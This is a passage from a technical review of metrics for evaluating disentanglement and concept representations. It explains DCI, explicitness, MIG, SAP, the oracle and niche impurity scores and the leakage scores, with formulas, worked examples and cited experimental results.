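| Normalise R, compute entropies and average | Indirectly, through R and the number of concepts K |
| Compute informativeness on test images | Directly, to measure the error |

An evaluator needs labels to train the probes, even if the model itself learned without any, as all four models in the teapot experiment did. A unit that tracks only an unlabelled concept looks dead, and a unit that mixes an unlabelled concept with a labelled one can look perfectly disentangled. Eastwood and Williams describe their framework as limited to synthetic data from which the true factors can be recovered, so applying it to photographs with human labels goes beyond the scope they describe.

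### Explicitness and size

A strong enough probe can recover most concepts from almost anything that contains them, including the original image. Eastwood and colleagues tested this on MPI3D-Real, a set of about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven labelled factors. Small neural networks trained as probes on the raw pixels reached an informativeness of 0.99, as high as probes trained on the units of a VAE. Informativeness alone therefore doesn't show that a model has made the concepts easier to find.

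To measure this, they added explicitness (E), which is high when simple probes do nearly as well as complicated ones. The evaluator trains probes of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T, for example decision trees that may ask more and more questions in a row. Plotting each probe's loss ℓ_t against its capacity gives a loss-capacity curve. Let ℓ_best be the lowest loss that the representation allows, and t* the step at which a probe reaches it. The area between the curve and this lowest loss is

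AULCC = Σ from t = 2 to t* of [½(ℓ_(t−1) + ℓ_t) − ℓ_best] · (κ_t − κ_(t−1))

and the explicitness for one concept is

E_j = 1 − AULCC / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_base − ℓ_min)]

Here ℓ_base is the loss from guessing and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that any representation could allow, usually 0. E_j is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and 0 if the loss falls linearly from ℓ_base to ℓ_min as capacity grows. The model's explicitness is the average of E_j over concepts.

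For the earlier unit with values from 0 to 3, suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers and the trees have one, two or three questions in a row. For "red wing", one question is enough ("is the value above 1.5?"), so the area is 0 and E is 1. For "black bill", the best tree with one question is wrong for 25% of images, and the best tree with two is never wrong. The area is ½(0.25 + 0) · 1 = 0.125, the denominator is ½ · 2 · 0.5 = 0.5, and E is 0.75. E averages about 0.88 over the two concepts, even though the unit's disentanglement is 0.

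Eastwood and colleagues made the contrast between ease of use and separation clearer with two artificial representations. One consisted of the true factors with a little noise added. In the other, every unit was a weighted sum of all the factors, with nearly equal weights. These are some of their results on MPI3D-Real with small neural networks as probes:

| Representation | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
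| True factors with noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Weighted sums of true factors | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The weighted sums have low disentanglement and completeness because every unit mixes all the factors. They still get the maximum explicitness score with a linear probe, which can undo the mixing. With random forests, their explicitness fell to 0.72, since each split in a tree uses only one unit and approximating a weighted sum takes many splits.

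The choice of probe changed the disentanglement score of the raw pixels even more, from 0.22 with neural networks to 0.84 with random forests. With random forests, the β-VAE scored only 0.39, less than half the score of the raw pixels. The two kinds of probe also used different importance measures, and Eastwood and colleagues say this choice strongly influences D and C. A disentanglement score therefore means little unless we know which probe and importance measure produced it.

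They also tested whether explicitness is useful in practice. They built 14 simple tasks from the seven factors and solved them with simple probes on 30 different representations. With linear probes, average performance correlated at 0.96 with explicitness, but only 0.15 with disentanglement. With random forests, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.80. The strong correlation with explicitness is unsurprising, because explicitness is higher when simple probes can predict the factors, and the tasks involved using simple probes to predict quantities made from those factors.

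The last addition is size, S = K / L, the number of true factors divided by the number of units. It is 1 when the two are equal and close to 0 for a very large representation. Eastwood and colleagues report it because larger representations tend to score better on the other measures. When they increased an autoencoder's representation from 5 units to 500, informativeness rose from 0.75 to 1.0 and explicitness from 0.74 to 0.93, while size fell from 1.4 to 0.01. The explicitness of the raw pixels is less impressive given their size of 0.001.

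### What perfect scores imply about the true factors

A representation identifies the true factors if it recovers them, apart from changes we agree to ignore, such as reordering the units. Eastwood and colleagues proved that perfect scores correspond to three kinds of identification. The examples in the table assume that the true factors are an object's size and rotation, both on a scale centred on 0.

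| Perfect scores | What the units contain | Example of two units |
|---|---|---|
| I = E = 1 | Linear mixtures that a linear probe can undo | size + rotation, size − rotation |
| D = C = I = 1 | One factor per unit, perhaps on a distorted scale | rotation³, size |
| D = C = I = E = 1 | One factor per unit, up to order and sign | −rotation, size |

If D = C = I = 1, every row of R has exactly one entry above 0 because disentanglement is 1, and every column does because completeness is 1. When there are as many units as factors, R must then pair each factor with its own unit. Because informativeness is 1, each factor is an exact function of its unit, and if that function can be reversed, the unit is also an exact function of the factor. If the probe is also linear, the function can only multiply by a constant, which must be 1 or −1 because the units and factors all have the same variance.

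The results involving explicitness assume that the simplest probe is linear. Those involving disentanglement and completeness also assume that there are as many units as factors, that the probe is an invertible function, and that a unit has an importance of 0 only if the probe doesn't use it. Common choices break these assumptions. Random forests are not invertible. SAGE, the importance measure that Eastwood and colleagues used for their neural network probes, averages a unit's effect on performance, so a unit that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts could get an importance of 0.

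The proof also doesn't cover binary concepts, because a label of 0 or 1 doesn't determine a soft score. A model could therefore have D = C = I = 1 on such concepts and still have leakage.

Sometimes no method can identify the factors. Eastwood and Williams give the example of data that depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is the same in every direction, like a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data. Disentanglement and completeness then depend on which axes the model happens to learn, but informativeness remains valid.

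The theorems cover only scores of exactly 1. When scores are lower, Eastwood and colleagues suggest checking which is furthest from 1. Mueller and colleagues do this for language model features. They take low completeness as a sign that a concept is split across many features, low disentanglement as a sign that features mix concepts, and low informativeness as a sign that the features don't encode the concept at all.

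### The other meaning of "completeness"

Many papers on concept-based models use "completeness" to mean task sufficiency, as the PyC tutorial does. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls a set of concepts complete if their scores are enough to recover the model's predictions. The completeness score is 1 if the concepts allow the same accuracy as the full model, and 0 if they allow accuracy no better than random guessing.

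Completeness can be 1 while task sufficiency is 0. Yeh and colleagues illustrate task sufficiency with a yes-or-no label that depends on whether an odd number of concepts are present. A lamp with three switches works this way if it is on only when one or three switches are up. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the others, and a dataset records only the first two. A model with one accurate unit for each recorded switch has completeness, disentanglement and informativeness scores of 1. But the third switch can always reverse the outcome, so the two units predict the lamp's state no better than chance, and task sufficiency is 0.

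For the opposite case, suppose the dataset records all three switches and each of the model's three units is a different weighted sum of all of them, with nearly equal weights. A predictor can work out every switch's position from the three sums, so task sufficiency is 1. But predicting each switch depends on all three units, so completeness is close to 0.

Recent papers still use "completeness" to mean that the concepts are sufficient for the task. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats CUB as "concept-complete" because its 112 concepts predict the species perfectly, and creates an incomplete version by keeping only 22 of them. Completeness in this sense is a property of the dataset's concept list, independent of any trained model. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that most concept-based models are built on the implicit assumption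 that this list is complete, although it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. For example, a model meant to recognise reptiles may do badly if the list omits scales.

"Disentanglement" has a second meaning. *CBM-Bench* (2026) defines "dictionary disentanglement" for SAEs as 1 minus the average similarity between the directions that different units represent, counting negative similarities as 0. Computing it requires no concept labels. An SAE whose units point in different directions can score close to 1 even if none of them matches a concept that a person would recognise.

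## Formal objections and disagreement between metrics

Disentanglement and completeness each reduce an importance matrix to one number, which discards most of its detail. Critics have found several matrices where the lost detail matters and the disentanglement score, D, seems too low or too high.

### One strong concept and ten weak ones

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, proposed two tests for a metric. The metric should give a high score to every representation that has the property it measures, and a low score to every representation that lacks it. They argue that the disentanglement score D fails both tests.

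Their example for the first test has 11 concepts and 11 units. Each unit has 80% of its importance on one concept and 2% on each of the other ten. Its entropy is

H = −(0.8 · log₁₁ 0.8 + 10 · 0.02 · log₁₁ 0.02) ≈ 0.07 + 0.33 = 0.40

so D is 0.60. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider this too low, because each unit captures one concept well and all the others equally poorly.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example alone does not show that 0.60 is wrong. A fifth of each unit's importance lies outside its main concept, and a unit with all its importance on one concept would still score 1. The objection is more convincing when such a unit is compared with one whose remaining 20% falls on a single other concept. The last column shows a simple alternative to entropy, the gap between a unit's largest and second-largest shares.

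| Importance of the unit | 1 − entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on one concept, 2% on each of ten others | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 80% on one concept, 20% on one other | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The second unit has the higher entropy score, although the first is arguably easier to name because no other concept comes close to its main one. The gap, however, cannot distinguish a unit split equally between two concepts from one spread equally over all 11. Both have a gap of 0, while their entropy scores are 0.71 and 0. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of 13 metrics, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) count this ability to separate the two cases as an advantage of the entropy score.

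The problem grows with the number of concepts. In the example, each small share is one fortieth of the large one. If the same ratio held for the 112 concepts usually taken from CUB, the main concept would have 26% of the unit's importance, and the score would fall to 0.14. Probes trained on limited data can produce many small importances by chance, so a low D on a long list of concepts may partly reflect noise.

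### Concepts that no unit captures

For the second test, Sepliarskaia and colleagues use a matrix in which one of two concepts is barely captured.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Unit 1 scores 1 and has 91% of the total importance. Unit 2 scores 0.53 but has only 9%, so the weighted average D is 0.957. Weighting by importance keeps dead units from distorting D, but it also keeps D high when the model has almost missed a concept.

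Joshi and colleagues proved a more general version in 2026. Suppose the true factors are independent and a model captures some perfectly but drops the rest. With enough data, no unit helps to predict a dropped factor, so its column in the importance matrix approaches 0 and D approaches 1. They proved the same for completeness, but with each concept weighted by its total importance. The original formula weights all concepts equally, and a column of zeros then requires dividing 0 by 0.

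The result also depends on whether the evaluator rescales each column to sum to 1, as Eastwood and colleagues do. Rescaling gives a dropped concept's column the same total as every other column, even if its importances were negligible. The table shows the effect with ten concepts if those importances are spread evenly over the remaining units.

| Concepts captured, of 10 | D, no rescaling | D, columns rescaled | D, rank correction | Informativeness |
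|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This may explain an inconsistency in the paper by Joshi and colleagues, which describes D in their simulations as perfect after nine out of ten factors are lost, but also as declining steadily.

The rank correction comes from Rotman, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus*. They multiply the usual score by the rank of the importance matrix divided by the number of concepts:

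D = (rank(R) / K) · Σᵢ ρᵢ · Dᵢ

The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. If five units capture five of ten concepts and the other columns are 0, the rank is 5 and the correction halves D. Extra dead units don't change the rank, so the correction doesn't penalize them.

However, the rank ignores how large the entries are. The two-concept matrix above has a rank of 2, so the correction leaves its score at 0.957. A little noise in an empty column usually raises the rank, so the correction works best with a probe such as the lasso, which can set importances to exactly 0.

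Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the metric 3CharM. It assigns each unit to the concept with which it shares the most mutual information, and subtracts the unit's second-highest mutual information with any concept from its highest. Each concept's score is the largest difference among its units, or 0 if it has no units. The final score is the sum of these scores divided by the total entropy of the concepts, so a missing concept always lowers it. 3CharM does not measure completeness, though. Carbonneau and colleagues, who call the same formula DCIMIG, found that it gave a perfect score even when every concept was copied into four units.

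### Dependence on the probe

The scores for raw pixels showed how much D can depend on the probe, but not which probe was right. Carbonneau and colleagues tested probes on artificial representations for which they knew the right answer.

In one test, eight units contained only random noise, unrelated to the eight factors. The lasso still gave disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3, because the few weights that its penalty leaves nonzero by chance look like clear links between units and factors.

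In another test, eight units contained two identical copies of each of four factors. A random forest gave a completeness of 0.7, close to the 0.67 that the formula gives when two of the eight units are equally important for predicting a factor. The lasso gave 1, because one copy was enough to predict the factor and the penalty discouraged using the other. With four copies of each of two factors, the forest's score fell to 0.4 while the lasso's stayed at 1.

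Carbonneau and colleagues therefore prefer random forests, but these need careful tuning. They warn that a forest that fits noise in its training data will make disentanglement and completeness too low and informativeness too high. Random forests were also the slowest method they tested, and the scores were still likely to be off by about 0.03 with 10,000 samples.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in trained models by applying the D formula to three kinds of matrix: importances from boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones), mutual information, and the accuracy of a linear classifier that sees one unit at a time. The models' ranking generally differed between the three matrices. For one model trained on Shapes3D, object colour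 and size appeared the most mixed in the boosted-tree matrix, but viewing angle and wall colour appeared the most mixed in the mutual information matrix, so an evaluator using D to decide what to fix would have got a different answer from each.

### Correlated concepts

All the metrics that Carbonneau and colleagues reviewed assume that the factors are independent. Their example is a set of fruit images labelled with type and colour. Type and colour are different concepts, but knowing that a fruit is a banana makes yellow more likely, so the part of a representation that encodes type also helps to predict colour.

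Correlation alone need not lower D. If one unit tracks wing length exactly and another tracks body length exactly, a probe for wing length has no need of the body unit. The trouble starts when the units are imperfect. Suppose both lengths have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and each unit equals its own length plus independent noise with variance s². The best linear probe for wing length then uses both units. The weight on the body unit, relative to the weight on the wing unit, is

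ρs² / (1 + s² − ρ²)

This is 0 if there is no correlation or no noise. With ρ = 0.8 and s² = 0.25, it is about 0.33, so the wing unit has 75% of the importance for wing length and the body unit has 25%. For body length, the shares are reversed. D falls from 1 to 0.19, although neither unit has changed and neither responds to the other's concept. The fall is especially steep because there are only two concepts, but D would still fall to 0.76 with ten concepts in five such pairs.

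Body length is useful evidence about wing length when the wing unit is noisy, so a probe that predicts wing length can properly give weight to body length, but its weights then don't describe what each unit contains. Many attributes in CUB and CelebA are correlated, and no model predicts all of them perfectly, so this combination is likely to be common. One remedy is an impurity score, which accounts for how well the true concepts predict one another.

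Joshi and colleagues analysed an extreme case in which one factor is an exact function of another, such as z₂ = z₁³, and each unit is a perfect copy of one factor. A decision tree can use either unit to predict either factor, because cubing preserves the order of values. If the trees use both units equally, D is 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with 20. A linear probe still gives a D of 1, because each factor's own unit already predicts it perfectly. Joshi and colleagues instead attribute this result to z₁ and z₁³ being uncorrelated when z₁ is normally distributed, but the correlation between them is about 0.77.

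The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches units to concepts by correlation. When the concepts are themselves correlated, it can make mixed units look separate, which is the opposite of D's bias. For example, if a unit equals wing length plus half of body length, its correlation with wing length is 0.89 when the two lengths are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8. Joshi and colleagues proved that for mixtures like this, MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1.

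### More units than concepts

Joshi and colleagues also found that D can rise just because a model has more units. They made every unit a weighted sum of all five factors, so no unit stood for a single factor. D was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many units as factors, and rose to about 0.80 with ten times as many. An SAE may have hundreds of units for every labelled concept, so a high D could be misleading there too.

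They set out four properties that a good metric should have:

- Correlation between the true factors does not change the score.
- The score falls if the model loses a factor that carries information of its own, but not if it drops a redundant one.
- Extra units do not change the score.
- Random units score about 0.

None of the six metrics in their summary has all four. The second is particularly hard to satisfy. For example, voltage equals current times resistance, so a model that records current and resistance loses no information by leaving out voltage. In the simulations, no metric detected a redundancy that involved several factors.

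These results come from constructed representations with continuous factors. The analysis does not cover discrete factors, such as the yes-or-no concepts used in most CBMs.

### The mutual information gap and SAP

Two other metrics often appear beside D. The mutual information gap (MIG) starts with the mutual information between each concept and each unit. For each concept, it takes the difference between the two highest values and divides it by the concept's entropy:

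MIG = (1/K) · Σⱼ [I(best unit; zⱼ) − I(second-best unit; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ)

Separated attribute predictability (SAP) also uses a gap, but between the scores of predictors that each use only one unit. For a continuous concept, the score is the R² of a linear regression, so SAP can be low just because the relationship between unit and concept is curved. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give the example of two units that equal z₁¹⁵ and z₂¹⁵, where the factors z₁ and z₂ are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each unit determines its factor exactly, but SAP is only 0.32.

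MIG and SAP are closer to completeness than to disentanglement, although they are known as disentanglement metrics. Neither penalizes a unit that captures several concepts. In an example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, two concepts, each with an entropy of 1 bit, have one unit each and share a third. Each concept has mutual information a with its own unit and b with the shared unit. With mutual information as the importance, disentanglement is D = a / (a + b), while MIG = |a − b|.

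| a, own unit | b, shared unit | D | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.009 |

In the second row, the shared unit holds most of the information about both concepts. MIG is as high as in the first row, but D is low. In the last row, the units contain almost no information about either concept. D is high because it depends only on proportions, while MIG is close to 0.

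*Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) describes this behaviour of MIG and SAP as degenerate. As the units lose information, every entry in the matrix approaches 0, and so does every gap. A MIG near 0 may therefore mean that several units share each concept, as in the third row, or that no unit captures any concept. MIG also cannot show how many units share a concept, since it was 0 for both the two-copy and the four-copy representations that Carbonneau and colleagues tested.

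### How far the metrics agree in practice

Locatello and colleagues ran what is still the largest comparison, training more than 14,000 models on eight datasets. They used six variations on the VAE designed to separate factors without labels. Most of the metrics ranked the models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, but they agreed only mildly on the other datasets, including Shapes3D.

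MIG and D were one of the two pairs that agreed best, which is surprising because they measure different properties. Part of the explanation is that the metrics were computed from different matrices. When Locatello and colleagues computed every formula from the same matrix, MIG and SAP agreed strongly with completeness and less strongly with D. Another possible reason is that the models rarely had units that would make the metrics disagree, such as one unit that captures several concepts no other unit captures.

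Individual models could still get very different scores. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one unit at a time and viewed the resulting images. One had a MIG of 0.66 and a D of 0.77, and the other had a MIG of 0.33 and a D of 0.94.

Locatello and colleagues also measured how much this matters for choosing a model. They used one metric to select the best training settings, then compared a model trained with those settings to a randomly chosen one. The selected model did at least as well in 82% of trials when they judged both models by the same metric on the same dataset, but in only 62% when they used a different metric.

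Carbonneau and colleagues found even less agreement in a smaller experiment. They trained a β-VAE with 36 combinations of settings on each of two datasets, one of car images and one of toy photographs. Many pairs of metrics agreed only weakly on how to rank the models, and some pairs tended to rank them in opposite orders. Two researchers could therefore choose different models just because they used different metrics, even if both metrics were designed to measure the same property.

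More recent results show the same pattern. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), DIP-VAE-II had the highest DCI score on Shapes3D (0.867), while a β-VAE had the highest MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224). Each score is an average of only three training runs, so the exact order could change.

Both large comparisons nevertheless recommend the DCI approach. Locatello and colleagues suggest computing it from boosted trees or mutual information, and ideally from both. Carbonneau and colleagues call DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, but their artificial tests used only independent factors, so their recommendation may not hold for datasets with correlated concepts.

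### Reading the three scores together

Defenders of DCI reply that D was always meant to be read alongside the other scores. Eastwood and colleagues report it separately from completeness because the two measure different properties, and their proof about recovering the true factors also relies on informativeness. Carbonneau and colleagues also favour separate scores, because representations with quite different faults can get the same combined score.

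Reporting informativeness alongside D answers several of the objections. A model that captures five of ten independent concepts may have a D of 1, but its informativeness is 0.5. Random noise can get a D above 0.3 with the lasso, but its informativeness is close to 0. Average informativeness can still hide a missing concept, because losing one of 112 lowers it by less than 0.01. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore advise reporting scores for each concept as well.

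Separate scores help less when the concepts are correlated, because all three depend on the same probes. In the example with wing and body length, D and completeness are both 0.19, while informativeness is 0.83, slightly higher than the 0.80 it would be without the correlation. On Mueller and colleagues' interpretation, the low scores would suggest that units mix concepts and that concepts are split across units, but neither is true here. An evaluator could catch the mistake by adding noise to the true labels until they are about as accurate as the model's units, then scoring them the same way. The noisy labels would also get a D of 0.19, so the low score is not evidence that the model mixes the two lengths.

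## Constructed tests: information hidden inside accurate concept scores

Correlated concepts can make a model's disentanglement score too low. It can also be too high, because a concept score can be right for every image and still contain information about other concepts. Nobody knows exactly what information a trained model's concept scores contain, so researchers construct scores or datasets with a known fault and check which metrics respond to it.

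### Four concepts in the decimals of a fifth

In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) generated 3,000 examples with five yes-or-no concepts. To correlate the concepts, they drew five numbers for each example from a joint normal distribution with covariances of 0.25 and counted a concept as present if its number was at least 0.

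They then wrote two sets of concept scores by hand, without training a model. In the pure version, a present concept gets a random score between 0.95 and 1, and an absent concept gets one between 0 and 0.05. In the impure version, each score stays within the same range, but its exact value also encodes the other four concepts. Four yes-or-no concepts have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so they divided each range into 16 equal parts, one per combination.

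Suppose the concepts are red wing, black bill, large size, striped breast and webbed feet, and a bird has the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. For the red wing score, the other four values are 0, 1, 0, 1, and 0101 is 5 in binary. Each of the 16 parts of the upper range is 0.05/16 = 0.003125 wide, so part 5, counting from 0, starts at 0.95 + 5 × 0.003125, or about 0.9656.

| Concept | True value | The other four | As a number | Range of the impure score |
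|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 1 | 0101 | 5 | 0.9656 to 0.9688 |
| Black bill | 0 | 1101 | 13 | 0.0406 to 0.0438 |
| Large size | 1 | 1001 | 9 | 0.9781 to 0.9813 |
| Striped breast | 0 | 1011 | 11 | 0.0344 to 0.0375 |
| Webbed feet | 1 | 1010 | 10 | 0.9813 to 0.9844 |

Anyone who knows the code can work out all five concepts from a red wing score of 0.967. But every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so accuracy, F1 and AUC are perfect for both versions. The table gives the values of other metrics for both versions, multiplied by 100. R⁴ is a non-linear metric related to SAP. Lower is better only for the two impurity scores, which are defined below.

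| Metric | Pure scores | Impure scores |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 99.99 | 99.50 |
| MIG | 99.93 | 99.93 |
| SAP | 48.74 | 48.83 |
| R⁴ | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| Oracle impurity score | 4.69 | 22.58 |
| Niche impurity score | 66.25 | 72.36 |

The fall in disentanglement was statistically significant, but an evaluator who saw 99.50 would be unlikely to suspect a problem. The score stays high because disentanglement depends on which units a probe uses when it has all of them. To predict "webbed feet", a tree needs only one threshold on the webbed feet score. The red wing score contains the same information, but extracting it takes 31 thresholds, because the answer changes from each of the 32 parts to the next. The probe therefore makes little use of the red wing score, and the importance matrix looks almost perfect.

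MIG did not detect the code for a different reason. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated mutual information by sorting the scores, which run from 0 to 1, into 20 bins about 0.05 wide, so all 16 parts of a range fell into the same bin. With much finer bins and enough data, MIG would fall close to 0, because every score would carry full information about every concept.

One constructed example is enough to prove that a metric can miss a fault, since the researchers put the fault there themselves. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce 16 neat subdivisions, so this test doesn't show how often the concept scores of real models contain hidden information, or whether the standard metrics would detect it in a simpler form.

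### The oracle impurity score

The idea behind the impurity scores comes from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). If two concepts are independent, the score for one should not help predict the other, so the AUC should be about 0.5. In a small constructed dataset with three concepts, the paper's CBMs had AUCs above 0.6 when predicting any concept from another concept's score. Leaving one concept out of training raised the AUC for predicting it from the other scores to about 0.75.

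An expected AUC of 0.5 is wrong for correlated concepts, because even the true label for "black wing" helps to predict "black bill". The oracle impurity score (OIS) therefore compares each learned score with the true label for the same concept:

1. For each pair of concepts i and j, train a small neural network to predict the true value of j from the learned score for i alone. Call its AUC on held-out examples A_ij.
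2. Do the same with the true label for i as the input, which gives the oracle value A*_ij.
3. Combine the differences over all k² pairs, including the pairs where i = j:

OIS = (2/k) · √( Σᵢⱼ (A_ij − A*_ij)² )

OIS is twice the root mean square of the differences. An AUC difference is at most 0.5, so OIS runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has two independent concepts, and its "red wing" score is perfect but also predicts "black bill" with an AUC of 0.9. The oracle value is 0.5, so one of the four differences is 0.4 and the rest are 0. OIS is then (2/2) · 0.4 = 0.4.

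OIS can detect the code in the decimals because it uses each score on its own. The probe no longer has the black bill score, so it must predict black bills from the red wing score.

However, the probes found only part of the code. A perfect probe would have an AUC of 1 for every pair, while the oracle value is about 0.58 for two different concepts with the stated correlation. OIS would then be about 75 on the table's scale, instead of 22.58. The probes had a single hidden layer of 32 units and trained for only 25 passes through the data, probably too little to resolve parts 0.003 wide. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that larger probes hardly changed OIS on dSprites, but the extra information in those trained models may have been easier to read.

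The pure scores should have an OIS of 0, because they contain nothing beyond the true labels. Their actual OIS of 4.69 corresponds to a typical AUC error of 0.023 in the probes. Squaring the differences prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling, so noise in the probes always raises OIS.

A high OIS can also mean that a score contains too little information. If one of two independent concepts has a perfect score and the other has a random one, OIS is 0.5, even though neither score contains information about the other concept. OIS also takes a lot of computation. The 112 concepts usually taken from CUB require 12,544 probes for the learned scores and about as many for the true labels.

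### The niche impurity score

Information can also be spread over several scores so that no single score reveals it. Suppose the decimals of the "black bill" score contain a random 0 or 1. The decimals of the "large size" score contain the same digit if the bird has a red wing, and the other digit if it doesn't. Neither score alone helps predict "red wing", but together they determine it.

The niche impurity score (NIS) looks for information of this kind. For each concept j, the evaluator sets aside every learned score whose absolute correlation with the true concept exceeds a threshold β. These scores form the concept's niche. A classifier then predicts the concept from the remaining scores, and its AUC is the niche impurity, NI_j(β). NIS averages this over all concepts and all thresholds:

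NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σⱼ NI_j(β) dβ

A value of 0.5 means the scores outside the niche contain no information about the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues approximate the integral with thresholds in steps of 0.05.

NIS has no oracle value to subtract, so real correlations between concepts raise it, which helps explain why even the pure scores got 66.25 instead of 50. Inaccurate scores raise it too. Suppose the concepts are independent, each is present in half the images, and every hard score is right 85% of the time. A score's correlation with its own concept is then 0.7. When β is above 0.7, the score is no longer in the niche, so the classifier can use it and reaches an AUC of 0.85. NIS is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.61, even though the scores contain no hidden information.

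### Backgrounds that reveal the answer

A more realistic test is to put a shortcut in the training images and let the model learn it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned the five varying factors of dSprites into five yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the shape is in the left half of the image, and used them to define eight classes. They made a second training set in which the background brightness of a random 75% of the images depended on the class.

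They trained identical CBMs on the two sets and tested both on images with the normal background. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the model trained with the shortcut was much worse at predicting the class. Since the concepts fully determine the class, that model's label predictor must have been using something besides the concepts. The researchers attribute this to its concept scores also encoding the background. Both OIS and NIS were higher for this model.

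The impurity scores could detect the background because it was a clue to the class, which depends on the labelled concepts. Neither score can detect information unrelated to every labelled concept. For example, both would have missed information about which camera took the picture if the camera was unrelated to the five concepts.

The impurity scores also distinguished two CBMs that responded differently to interventions. The models had similar concept and task accuracy on dSprites, but one passed probabilities to its label predictor and the other passed logits. Replacing randomly chosen concept scores with the true values made the model with probabilities more accurate and the model with logits less accurate. OIS and NIS were both considerably higher for the model with logits.

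Users have to set probabilities and logits differently, so the researchers repeated the test with two logit models. Their encoders were the same size, but one model had a smaller label predictor. That model again had higher impurity scores, and giving it the true concept values again made it less accurate, while the other model became more accurate. Each comparison involved only two models, so the results can't show how reliably OIS or NIS predicts the effect of an intervention.

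Training with concept labels did not guarantee a low OIS. Concept whitening uses these labels and is designed to make its units uncorrelated, but its OIS was at least as high as that of methods that learn without them.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) constructed a case in which both impurity scores, OIS and NIS, fail to detect a problem. Its images contain two objects, so a concept about one object should not depend on the pixels of the other. Three-layer and seven-layer networks differed widely in how much altering irrelevant parts of the image changed their concept scores. OIS and NIS indicated no impurity in any of these networks because, like F1, they only compare outputs with labels.

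### Concept-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores based on mutual information, which they call leakage scores. Concept-task leakage (CTL) measures how much more a learned score ĉᵢ reveals about the task label y than the true concept cᵢ does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

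Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more two learned scores reveal about each other than the two true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

A model's CTL is the average over concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of different concepts.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate leakage with a task in which the label is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present. To turn this into a small calculation, suppose the concepts are independent and each is present half the time. The score for concept 2 is exactly right, and the score for concept 1 takes three values:

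| c₁ | c₂ | Label | Score for concept 1 | Score for concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both scores are always correct. But the score for concept 1 also determines the label, since the label is 0 only when the score is 0.05. The label is 1 in three cases out of four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The true value of concept 1 accounts for 0.31 of these bits, and the learned score accounts for all 0.81. CTL₁ is therefore (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62. CTL₂ is 0, and the average is 0.31.

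The true concepts are independent. The learned scores share 0.5 bits of information, because the score for concept 1 also encodes concept 2 whenever concept 1 is absent. The learned scores have entropies of 1.5 bits and 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41.

ICL depends on how precisely the scores are recorded. If random noise split each value of the score for concept 1 into 16 equally likely values, the score's entropy would rise from 1.5 to 5.5 bits. ICL would fall from 0.41 to 0.21, although the score would contain as much information about concept 2 as before. CTL doesn't have this problem because it divides by the entropy of the label.

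CTL and ICL need to be read alongside concept accuracy. A unit that outputs pure noise scores 0 on both, because the formulas replace negative differences with 0.

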